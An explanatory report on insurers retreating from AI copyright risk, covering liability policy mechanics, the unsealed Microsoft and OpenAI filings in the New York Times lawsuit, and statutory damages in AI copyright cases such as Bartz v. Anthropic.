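# Insurers' retreat from AI copyright risk and the Microsoft "theft of labor" filings

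## What was reported in September 2026, and how does liability insurance work?

Liability insurance pays a business's legal costs and the damages it owes when someone outside the business sues it. In the United States, newspapers, authors and other copyright owners have brought dozens of suits against AI developers (companies that train AI models and offer them to others) for copying their work without permission. A company that uses someone else's model in its own business, known as a deployer, can also face a copyright suit over text or images the model produced for it. Insurers wrote most business policies without these risks in mind. Since late 2025, several insurers have moved to add AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove AI-related losses from cover.

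On September 17, 2026, previously redacted passages of a court filing became public in the case that the New York Times and other news publishers are pursuing against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. The case began in 2023 and concerns the use of millions of articles to train ChatGPT, according to Brittain (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft Execs' Quotes Threaten AI Copyright Defense, News Outlets Argue*. The two companies rely on fair use, a US copyright defense that permits some copying without permission. The filing is a 92-page brief on summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide all or part of a case without a trial. In it, the publishers quote Brent Hecht, Microsoft's Director of Applied Science, who called AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, pointed out that Hecht is a research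 scientist, not one of the company's top executives.

The next day the trade magazine Insurance Business published Sellers's *It's the "largest theft of labor in human history"* (2026). The headline continues "Insurers are backing away", and the subheading is "NY Times lawsuit documents raise important risk issue". Neither identifies an insurer, a type of policy or an exclusion. The magazine ran the article again on September 21 in its technology news.

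AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were already asking regulators to let them restrict AI claims ten months before the documents made headlines, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025), so the documents do not explain the start of the retreat. On the same day as Sellers's article, Insurance Business also published Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026), which raises the concern that most insurers' policies do not mention AI. Insurers can be "backing away" even if most policies do not mention AI, because the phrase covers many acts, most of which fall short of refusing to sell a policy.

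### The parts of a policy

A liability policy is a contract, usually for one year. The policyholder pays a premium, and in return the insurer promises, in the insuring clause, to pay for certain kinds of claim, up to a maximum called the limit. The policyholder bears the first part of each loss, called the retention. A large company may fund its retention through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Exclusions remove claims that the insuring clause would otherwise cover. An endorsement is a document the insurer attaches to the policy to change its terms, often by adding an exclusion.

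Suppose a copyright owner sues a company whose policy has a limit of $10 million above a retention of $500,000. The company's legal costs are $3 million and the case settles for $12 million, for a total of $15 million. If legal costs count against the limit, the insurer pays $10 million and the company pays $5 million. If the insurer pays legal costs on top of the limit, it pays $12.5 million and the company pays $2.5 million. Policies differ in how they treat legal costs, and in a long lawsuit this can matter about as much as the size of the limit.

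In US courts, the policyholder generally has to show that a claim fits the insuring clause, while the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. Courts also tend to read unclear wording against the insurer, since the insurer chose the words. An insurer that doesn't want to cover a risk therefore has good reason to exclude it explicitly rather than rely on an argument about what the policy was meant to cover.

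The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard US policy forms, and most insurers selling general liability cover base their policies on them. An ISO endorsement is available to all of those insurers at once, though each decides whether to attach it.

Insurers can also retreat from AI risk without adding an explicit AI exclusion, so counting exclusions will miss some of the retreat. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick describes some insurers that decline AI risks altogether and others that charge more or ask harder questions before they agree to cover a company. It also describes revised base forms with narrower definitions, which a policyholder may not notice until it makes a claim.

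### Who pays the lawyers

A liability insurer can owe a policyholder two separate duties. The duty to defend requires the insurer to pay for the defense of a suit that might be covered. The duty to indemnify requires it to pay a covered judgment or settlement.

The duty to defend is broader than the duty to indemnify and arises earlier. A judge usually decides whether it applies by comparing the plaintiff's complaint with the policy. If the allegations would potentially be covered if true, the insurer must pay for a defense, and in most states it must defend the whole suit even if only some of the allegations qualify. The duty to indemnify depends on what the plaintiff proves or what a settlement pays for, so an insurer can fund years of litigation without having to pay any of the judgment or settlement.

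Copyright suits against AI developers are slow, so an insurer's duty to defend is worth a lot of money. The New York Times case was in its third year in September 2026 and still at summary judgment. An exclusion that plainly covers everything in the complaint removes the defense along with the indemnity, so the company starts paying lawyers long before anyone decides whether it infringed. Some policies contain no duty to defend. Under many directors-and-officers policies, for instance, the company hires its own lawyers and the insurer reimburses the cost.

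### Which year's policy answers

A company buys a new policy every year or so, but it may be sued long after the events at issue. Insurers handle this delay in two ways.

An "occurrence" policy applies to injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the suit comes years later. If an injury happened in 2021 and the claim is first made in 2026, the 2021 policy applies. Under "claims-made" coverage, the 2026 policy would apply instead, because the date of the claim determines which policy is used. Claims-made policies often exclude conduct before a specified "retroactive date", and they commonly treat a series of related claims as one claim made on the date of the earliest.

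The difference between occurrence and claims-made cover determines how quickly a new exclusion takes effect. Suppose a developer copied articles in 2021 and renewed its insurance in 2026 with an AI exclusion. Under occurrence cover, the developer can still seek cover under its 2021 policy, which the new exclusion does not change. Under claims-made cover, the exclusion applies to a suit first brought in 2026, however old the copying, unless the suit counts as part of an earlier claim. New plaintiffs are still filing suits. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft in early September 2026, nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *Seattle Times, Newsday Sue OpenAI, Microsoft, Alleging Copyright Infringement* (2026).

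In general liability policies, "occurrence" also means, roughly, an accident. According to *The New AI Coverage Fight*, by the law firm Shumaker, an insurer might refuse to pay by arguing that a company that deployed AI on purpose cannot call the resulting injury an accident. In the standard form, that argument applies to bodily injury and property damage. Copyright falls under a different part of the policy, where cover depends on a list of named wrongs.

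### The lines of cover

Insurers sell liability cover in separate "lines", each for a different type of claim. The lines below are the ones that come up in disputes over AI.

| Line | What it covers | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability (CGL) | The basic business policy. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage; Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", including some copyright claims over advertisements. | Occurrence |
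| Tech errors-and-omissions (tech E&O) | Claims that a technology product or service failed or wronged a third party. | Claims-made |
| Media liability | Claims over published content, including copyright infringement and defamation. | Either |
| Cyber | Losses from hacking, data breaches and similar events. | Claims-made |
| Directors-and-officers (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders, and some claims against the company, over how it was run. | Claims-made |
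| Employment practices | Claims by workers and job applicants, such as discrimination. | Claims-made |
| Intellectual property | Infringement suits, as a specialist purchase. | Claims-made |

AI does not have its own row because the policy that responds usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. In Fenwick's example, a hiring tool that discriminates produces an employment claim. If the same company publishes AI-written marketing copy that infringes a copyright, the claim may fall under tech E&O, media liability or general liability. The insurer Chubb takes a similar view in its guide for risk managers, which treats AI as a multiplier of risks that companies already insure. For example, a chatbot's leak of personal information is still a privacy incident.

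In practice, it is not always clear which type of policy covers a claim. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Thomas Bentz, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, asked whether a claim belongs under general liability or cyber insurance if an AI program injures somebody. Shumaker warns that even when several policies may look relevant, there is no guarantee that any of them will pay.

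### Training claims and output claims

Copyright owners complain about AI in two ways, and insurance treats them very differently.

A training claim is an allegation that a developer copied works to train a model. The alleged wrong is complete before any customer uses the model, and the claim does not depend on whether the model ever reproduces any of the plaintiff's work. The defendant is normally the AI developer that made the copies, rather than a customer, such as a retailer, that later subscribes to the model.

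An output claim is a claim that something the model produced copies a particular work. Here the plaintiff has to point to the output and to the work and show that one takes protected expression from the other. The plaintiff may sue the developer whose service generated the material, the deployer that published or sold it, or both. A deployer has no safety in ignorance, since US copyright law does not require a plaintiff to prove that the defendant knew it was infringing. A retailer whose AI-written catalogue reproduces a photographer's caption can be liable even though nobody at the retailer had ever seen the original. (The AI supplier may have promised by contract to defend its customer in such a case. That promise is a vendor indemnity, and it is separate from insurance.)

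One lawsuit can contain both complaints. In December 2025, the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that it had built its "answer engine" on unlicensed copies of their journalism and that its answers could substitute for their websites, according to HaystackID, a legal data company. An answer that saves a reader the trip to a newspaper's site without reproducing the newspaper's wording may not itself infringe copyright. But it can still weaken the developer's defense against a training claim, because the effect on the market for the original bears on whether the copying was fair use. The quotations about substitution in the September filing matter mainly for that reason.

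Output claims resemble the claims over individual works that insurers have long covered for publishers and advertisers. A training claim concerns how a company built its product and can involve millions of works at once.

Copyright infringement made up 11.2 percent, or roughly 80, of the more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to figures in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Patent claims were slightly more common. Copyright may therefore be only one of an insurer's reasons for excluding AI, and perhaps not the main one.

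### Silent AI and silent cyber

Before the exclusions, most policies did not mention AI. Insurance lawyers use the term "silent AI" for AI risk that a policy neither names nor excludes, and so may cover by default. They took the term from "silent cyber", an episode that shows why insurers worry about risks their policies don't mention.

Insurers once sold companies property and liability policies written without hacking in mind. The policies covered certain kinds of damage and did not exclude damage that came through a computer. Insurers had collected no premium for this risk, and many did not know how large it was. According to the insurance broker Gallagher, the 2017 malware attack NotPetya forced the industry to face the problem.

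Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, dealt with it by requiring every policy either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them expressly. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) set out this requirement in a bulletin to underwriters on July 4, 2019. Policies that did neither were "non-affirmative" and had to change. The rule first applied to property damage policies starting on or after January 1, 2020, and other classes followed in stages, the last in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022). Where local law prevented an insurer from changing the wording, Lloyd's told it to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when adding up its exposure. Insurers also sold dedicated cyber policies, so a company could buy roughly the cover that its older policies had provided without insurers having priced it.

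AI seems to be following the same path, but faster and in a less orderly way. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers are hurrying partly because AI can repeat a single mistake thousands of times before anybody notices, and they have little loss history with which to price that risk. ISO introduced its generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These are optional, whereas Lloyd's gave an order, so one company's policy may exclude AI while its competitor's still does not mention it. In November 2026, Gallagher still described most policies as silent on AI.

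Insurers have paid for AI-related losses under policies that don't mention AI. In Gallagher's 2026 survey, about a fifth of insurance professionals knew of clients with AI-related losses or claims. Of that group, just over half reported full cover, 44 percent partial cover and 3 percent none. These figures rely on recollection and include AI losses of every kind, so they don't show how copyright claims fared. They do suggest that policyholders had cover that new exclusions could take away.

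How much coverage policyholders had to lose from an AI exclusion depends on the claim, because a policy that doesn't mention AI still covers only what falls within its insuring clause. If such a policy is for media liability and covers infringement in published content, it may well cover an AI-written article that copies someone else's. A general liability policy that covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertisements probably never covered a developer's copying of millions of news articles for training, with or without an AI exclusion.

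## What do the unsealed Microsoft and OpenAI documents say?

The remarks about theft come from internal Microsoft documents, but the public knows them mainly through quotations that the news publishers' lawyers chose for their brief. Lawyers get such documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. The publishers filed their brief on September 4, 2026. The public versions of that day's filings had black bars over traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' comments, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A version of the brief with far fewer redactions became public on September 17.

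### What the publishers are asking for

A party that moves for summary judgment argues that no trial is needed because the two sides have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, and the law requires a ruling in its favor on those facts. If the outcome depends on which witness to believe or on a fact that the evidence leaves open, a jury decides, not the judge. The publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all moved for summary judgment on September 4, so Judge Sidney Stein can rule for either side, split the issues, or deny all three motions and hold a trial.

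The plaintiffs are the New York Times, a group of newspapers that includes the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. They want Stein to reject the fair use defense and to find copying at five stages. Four are acquiring the articles, training on them, "grounding" (fetching web pages to answer a user's question) and output. The publishers' description of the fifth was still redacted in the September 4 version. For now they press the grounding and output claims only against Microsoft, because Stein has not yet decided a motion to sanction OpenAI.

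The publishers say that the defendants copied more than 10.8 million articles, which is the number of works they assert in the case. The Times alone asserts 6,030,928, published between 1928 and 2024. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million were used in training, and there is no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million or so. Stein may rule on even fewer, because the Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on close matches, where at least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The publishers would leave the rest to a jury.

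### Three remarks by Brent Hecht

Hecht works at Microsoft and is also a professor at Northwestern University, according to *Microsoftchef internt* (Colliander, 2026). Press accounts of the brief quote three of his remarks, which make different claims.

In one document, according to Constantin's report on the filing, Hecht wrote that people would come to see the way large models took in their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Hecht was predicting public opinion, which doesn't necessarily mean he shared it.

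The phrase "largest theft of labor in human history" comes from a second document. Hecht seems to be speaking for himself there, though he qualified the phrase with "perhaps". Without the surrounding text, one can't rule out that he was again describing how others would see it.

Hecht's third remark comes closest to a legal view. He thought the two companies might have to "make a complete mockery of the idea of fair use" to win, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft"* (2026). Even this remark is conditional, and Hecht is a scientist giving an opinion on a legal argument.

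Much of the coverage missed these differences. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor"*, left out Hecht's "perhaps" and presented his remark as an admission. CNA's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026) presented "astonishing theft" as the newspaper's allegation against OpenAI, although a Microsoft employee wrote the phrase. On the fullest accounts, Hecht made a prediction, a hedged description and a pessimistic comment about a defense, but didn't say that Microsoft had broken copyright law.

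TechSpot gives no dates for the remarks. If the comment about fair use refers to the Times lawsuit, Hecht made it after the Times sued on December 27, 2023. ChatGPT had been available for more than a year by then, so OpenAI had already copied the articles it used for the first version. A comment made that late can't show what anyone knew when OpenAI made those copies, but it could be relevant to later models.

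### Nick Turley and the "doom loop"

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote internally that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products. He said the products were already "largely substitutive" and expected them to become more so as they improved (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). The remark has had less attention than Hecht's, but it is probably more useful to the publishers because Turley runs the product and the remark bears directly on market harm.

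A Microsoft document about the company's AI content strategy says the strategy had started a "doom loop" that would damage both Microsoft's own models and the entire web. According to Constantin, the document describes an end product that threatens the economic foundations of its own suppliers. The reasoning seems to be that a chatbot depends on material that publishers pay to produce. If its answers keep readers away from the publishers' sites, the publishers earn less and produce less, and the chatbot eventually has worse material to draw on.

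Microsoft's data showed that its chatbot Copilot cut click-throughs to news sites by up to 94 percent compared with Bing, its conventional search engine. The September 4 version of the brief mentioned the declines for sites belonging to the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, but with the figures blacked out.

According to Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*, employees of both companies acknowledged internally for years that AI tools trained on news would probably replace publishers. The brief also includes a comment by OpenAI executive Greg Brockman that ChatGPT can predict and complete sentences from Times articles. Brockman's comment is about whether the model reproduces the newspaper's wording, while Turley's is about whether it draws away readers.

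### The companies' case

Neither company appears to have responded directly to the quotations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which the company updates as the case goes on, doesn't mention them. On that page, OpenAI accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The companies' substantive answer is in the motions they filed on September 4, before the public could read the quotations.

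Microsoft argued that a model that "captures the sweep of human language and knowledge" goes far beyond any earlier use or market for the articles, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). Microsoft also said that publishers can opt out of grounding and that there is "no evidence of market substitution for their works".

The central argument in OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) is that copyright protects an article's wording, not the facts in it. OpenAI's lawyers argue that the company copied the articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world, that this purpose differs from informing readers, and that ChatGPT answers in its own words.

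OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations to show how rarely the model repeats an article, and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012 percent. The publishers' experts found rates no higher than that in their own analyses. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports were 29 and 43 words. In a separate test, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and got no reproductions in more than 68,000 outputs.

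The publishers' experts then tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public cannot use. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4 percent of the text of each of those articles. OpenAI compares this with *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 case over Google's scanning of books. In that case, the appeals court found fair use even though the plaintiffs' experts had recovered 16 percent of a book from the short excerpts Google displayed.

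These figures are good evidence that ordinary users seldom get a Times article out of ChatGPT word for word, since experts on both sides found similar results. They provide little evidence about close paraphrase, and none about whether people who once visited news sites now ask a chatbot instead.

On that last question, OpenAI relies on Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He studied individual users' data and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his work but offered no such analysis of their own. It also points out that the Times has more revenue and subscribers than ever. That is weaker evidence, because a growing company can still lose sales it would otherwise have made, and the Times is not the only plaintiff. Another plaintiff, Ziff Davis, wrote down the value of its health media business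 by $54.8 million in August 2026 as advertising revenue fell, PPC Land reports, although AI may not have been the reason.

OpenAI's argument about the age of the articles is stronger. Over 95 percent of the Times works in the case appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. They include sports results from July 13, 1941, which few people buy a newspaper subscription to read. Training on an archive like this probably has little effect on demand for today's news.

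That argument doesn't work for grounding, where the chatbot may fetch an article published this morning, and Microsoft's click-through data mainly concern this use. The 94 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim that there is no evidence of substitution, unless "substitution" means replacing the publishers' wording rather than drawing away their visitors. OpenAI makes that distinction, arguing that the court in the Google case held that a sale lost because someone learned a fact from an excerpt is generally not a harm recognized under copyright law.

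### The US government's filing

On September 1, 2026, three days before the motions, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The brief is only advisory and appeared to be the US government's first intervention in the lawsuits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) bases its argument on treating training and output as separate uses. The department reasons that training can't provide a substitute for an article because it reveals nothing to the public. If a chatbot later reproduces an article, a court can consider that output separately. The department's lawyers give the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him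 anything for the books she later wrote.

The government also rejects "market dilution", a theory from a 2025 ruling in a case against Meta. Under this theory, large numbers of AI-written works can harm the market for the originals even if none of them copies protected wording. The publishers rely on the theory, and calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles with OpenAI's technology would cost roughly $6,800.

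The US Department of Justice also argues on policy grounds that requiring license fees might leave only the largest technology companies able to train models, and that slower AI development would threaten national security. It does not claim that the government authorized any of the copying.

If Stein agrees to consider training separately from output, Turley's remark and the click-through data become irrelevant to the training claims, however damaging they sound. He may not agree, because developers copy articles to build products that produce outputs, and the court in the Google case judged the scanning partly by what Google then let the public see. The government also limits its position on fair use to training, so the publishers can still contest grounding.

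### What an employee's opinion can prove

A judge decides fair use by looking at what the defendant did with the work and what effect that had, and an employee's choice of words doesn't change either. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role in the analysis. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang applied a similar limit earlier in this case when she refused the defendants' request for the Times's own statements about AI tools. She reasoned that fair use requires scrutiny of the defendant's use, according to SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft’s Fair Use Defense*.

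The word "labor" also weakens Hecht's best-known phrase as legal evidence. US copyright law protects original expression, and the effort that went into a work earns no protection by itself. OpenAI and the Justice Department both quote *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, to support the point that rewarding authors' labor isn't copyright's primary objective. AI companies could therefore have taken an enormous amount of other people's labor without paying for it and still not have infringed copyright.

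Opinions matter more as evidence of knowledge. Ordinary infringement doesn't require proof that the defendant knew, but willful infringement raises the maximum damages, and an insurer may try to use evidence of knowledge to avoid paying. Courts generally let a plaintiff use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns a matter within the employee's job, so Hecht's remarks may be used against Microsoft. They can't automatically be used against OpenAI, which did the training and, as far as the press accounts show, never employed him.

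Even against Microsoft, the remarks prove less than the headlines suggest, because knowing that people will call something theft is different from knowing that it is illegal. Microsoft can argue that it reasonably believed in its fair use defense, because two federal judges ruled for AI developers on training in 2025 and the government now agrees with them. Those rulings came years after the first copying, so they help Microsoft only by showing that the legal question was open. The publishers would have a stronger case with evidence that someone with authority over the training went ahead despite a warning.

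They may already have stronger evidence than Hecht's remarks. PPC Land, citing the brief, reports that OpenAI obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles under a license that limited their use to non-commercial language research, education and technology development. If OpenAI then used the articles to build a commercial product, the license terms are better evidence of what the company knew than a scientist's description of the whole industry.

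The internal documents are more useful as evidence of market harm. Turley was well placed to judge whether ChatGPT was replacing publishers' sites, and the click-through figures are measurements. How much they prove depends on the law Stein applies. If only the replacement of protected wording counts, Turley's phrase "largely substitutive" may describe a harm that copyright law doesn't remedy. If market dilution counts, his statement is close to direct evidence for the publishers. Even if the documents don't win the case, they could show a genuine factual dispute about market harm, which might be enough to defeat the defendants' motions and get the publishers to a jury.

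### Where the case stands in December 2026

The lawsuit has narrowed since 2023. In April 2025, Stein let the claims of direct and contributory copyright infringement go ahead but dismissed others, including unfair competition, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). He dismissed more claims on August 6, 2026. The core allegation, that the defendants copied the articles without permission, has survived.

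After the unsealing, OpenAI moved on September 23 to strike a study the plaintiffs had cited, because their lawyers had not disclosed that they had funded it. OpenAI says the court granted the motion and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers opposed the fair use motions in October, arguing that the companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles.

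On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive filings by outside parties, including the US government, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had asked the day before to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia argues that training the models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. A ruling along those lines would clear OpenAI of the training claims but leave it open to liability for a service it still runs.

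As of early December 2026, Stein does not appear to have ruled on the motions. Rijo reports that they were awaiting a ruling on November 2, and OpenAI's page on the case still listed no decision on fair use in late November.

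## How large can a copyright loss be for an AI company?

A copyright suit can cost an AI developer billions of dollars, because US law allows a copyright owner to collect a set amount per work without proving any loss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such suit. The loss depends mostly on how many works qualify and on whether training is fair use, which appeals courts have barely started to decide.

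### Statutory damages

A copyright owner who wins an infringement suit can ask for actual damages, which are the money the owner lost plus the profits the infringer made from the copying. In a case over AI training, that sum may be small or hard to prove. A license for one novel might not cost much, and it is hard to determine what share of a chatbot's revenue comes from that novel.

The owner can instead choose statutory damages under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, picks a sum between $750 and $30,000 for each work. If the owner proves willful infringement, meaning the defendant infringed knowingly or with reckless disregard, the maximum rises to $150,000 but the minimum stays at $750. A court can award as little as $200 if the defendant had no reason to believe it was infringing. The $750 minimum is the most common award in copyright cases,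 according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which approved the Anthropic deal.

The award is per work, however many copies the defendant made. A developer that copies one novel 50 times while preparing its data owes one award. The statute also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so an anthology of 30 stories may earn only one award. Newspapers may face a dispute over this rule because they often register many articles together. If the publishers in the New York Times case persuaded the court that each of the 10.8 million articles counted separately and qualified for an award, the minimum total would be $8.1 billion.

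Registration greatly limits the number of works that qualify for statutory damages. The owner generally must have registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing it. An owner who registers later can still sue, but only for actual damages. Most blog posts and personal photographs are not registered. A developer that copied a large part of the web may therefore not know how many of the works in its data qualify, and its insurer has even less information.

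The table shows the total a developer would owe for infringing 100,000 qualifying works at three levels of award, next to the same calculation for the 482,460 books in the Anthropic case. These totals are hypothetical and don't predict what any court would award.

| Award per work | 100,000 works | 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $75 million | $362 million |
| $30,000 (maximum without willfulness) | $3 billion | $14.5 billion |
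| $150,000 (maximum for willful infringement) | $15 billion | $72.4 billion |

Within each column, the highest total is 200 times the lowest, and the statute gives juries little guidance on choosing an amount in that range. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset*, three juries awarded $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million for the same 24 songs, which a woman had shared online. An appeals court restored the $222,000 award.

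A court might not let an award near the top of the table stand. Several courts have warned that statutory damages for a very large group of plaintiffs could violate the constitutional right to due process. But a developer deciding whether to go to trial can't count on a judge reducing the award afterward.

Besides suing for money, The Seattle Times and Newsday have asked for a court order to destroy any datasets or models that contain their articles, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. A developer that lost a model would have to pay to train a new one. Liability insurance generally wouldn't cover that cost, because it covers damages owed to others.

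### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether each of Anthropic's acts was fair use, as National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains. He found that training models on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it was transformative, meaning that it used the books for a new purpose. Buying print books and scanning them for a research library was also fair use. But he rejected the defense for the millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and kept in a general-purpose library.

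Anthropic has said that it did not train any commercially released model on the pirated book collections behind its $1.5 billion settlement. An insurer that had asked only whether Anthropic's training was fair use would have missed the risk of this loss.

In July 2025, Alsup certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the qualifying books. An author suing alone over two books can win at most $300,000 in statutory damages, while the class could ask for tens of billions of dollars.

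Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification, arguing that it put "inordinate pressure" on the company to settle regardless of the case's merits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). By mid-August, the company was also asking the court to halt the coming trial. On August 26, Anthropic announced a deal, according to Law360's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2025).

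The class covered far fewer books than Anthropic had downloaded, partly because of the registration rule. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identification numbers used by the book trade and Amazon. Its owner also had to register it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The final list contained 482,460 works, so the settlement comes to about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, roughly four times the statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum for willful infringement.

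Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Owners claimed 449,731 of the works, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the authors' lawyers filed that September. The lawyers expected to make a first payment of about $2,204 per work by November 15, often split between author and publisher. Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion plus interest by August 19, 2026, and owes the remaining $450 million by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner.

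The settlement leaves Anthropic open to further claims. Owners of listed books who stayed in the settlement gave up claims over past copying, but kept claims over the models' outputs and over Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and owners of unlisted books gave up no claims. Some of those outside the settlement have already sued separately, including the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul and the journalist John Carreyrou (Authors Alliance, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, 2026).

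### Why the settlement sets no precedent

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, although The Royal Gazette, reporting on an insurance panel in 2025, described it as "ordered" to pay. The difference matters to anyone using the case to predict the next one, because a precedent comes from a court's answer to a legal question. Judge Martínez-Olguín had to decide only whether the settlement was fair to the class, and she gave the risk of losing at trial as one reason to approve it.

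Other judges can still find Alsup's fair use ruling persuasive, but it doesn't bind them, even in the same courthouse, because a trial judge wrote it. The settlement ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review his reasoning.

The $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid is a poor guide to the value of training claims, because it settled claims over pirated copies and Anthropic had already won on training. A developer that copied articles from public websites might owe nothing if its training was fair use, or far more than $3,000 per work if a jury found willful infringement. Lawyers will probably still quote the figure in negotiations, since no comparable one exists.

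### Other fair use rulings and settlements

Two days after Alsup's decision, his colleague Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors over the training of its Llama models. Chhabria found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm.

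Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for the developer on training, but they disagreed about market competition and piracy. Alsup saw no copyright problem if AI-written books compete with human ones, and compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison and said such market dilution could often defeat a fair use defense. He judged Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of the training they served, whereas Alsup treated Anthropic's as a separate act. A developer with a pirated library could therefore have won before one judge and lost before the other.

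Because the Meta case was not a class action, Chhabria's ruling binds only the thirteen authors, and others can sue Meta with better evidence. The thirteen are also still suing Meta on another theory. In March 2026, National Law Review reports, Chhabria let them claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement by using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that can upload pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest.

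The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Ross, a startup, built a search engine for legal questions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 practice memos, each pairing a question with passages from court opinions. The contractor took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of legal points in opinions. The case concerned 2,243 headnotes.

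In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to replace Westlaw, advertised against it, and used its headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court regarded training as an intermediate step toward a competing service and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

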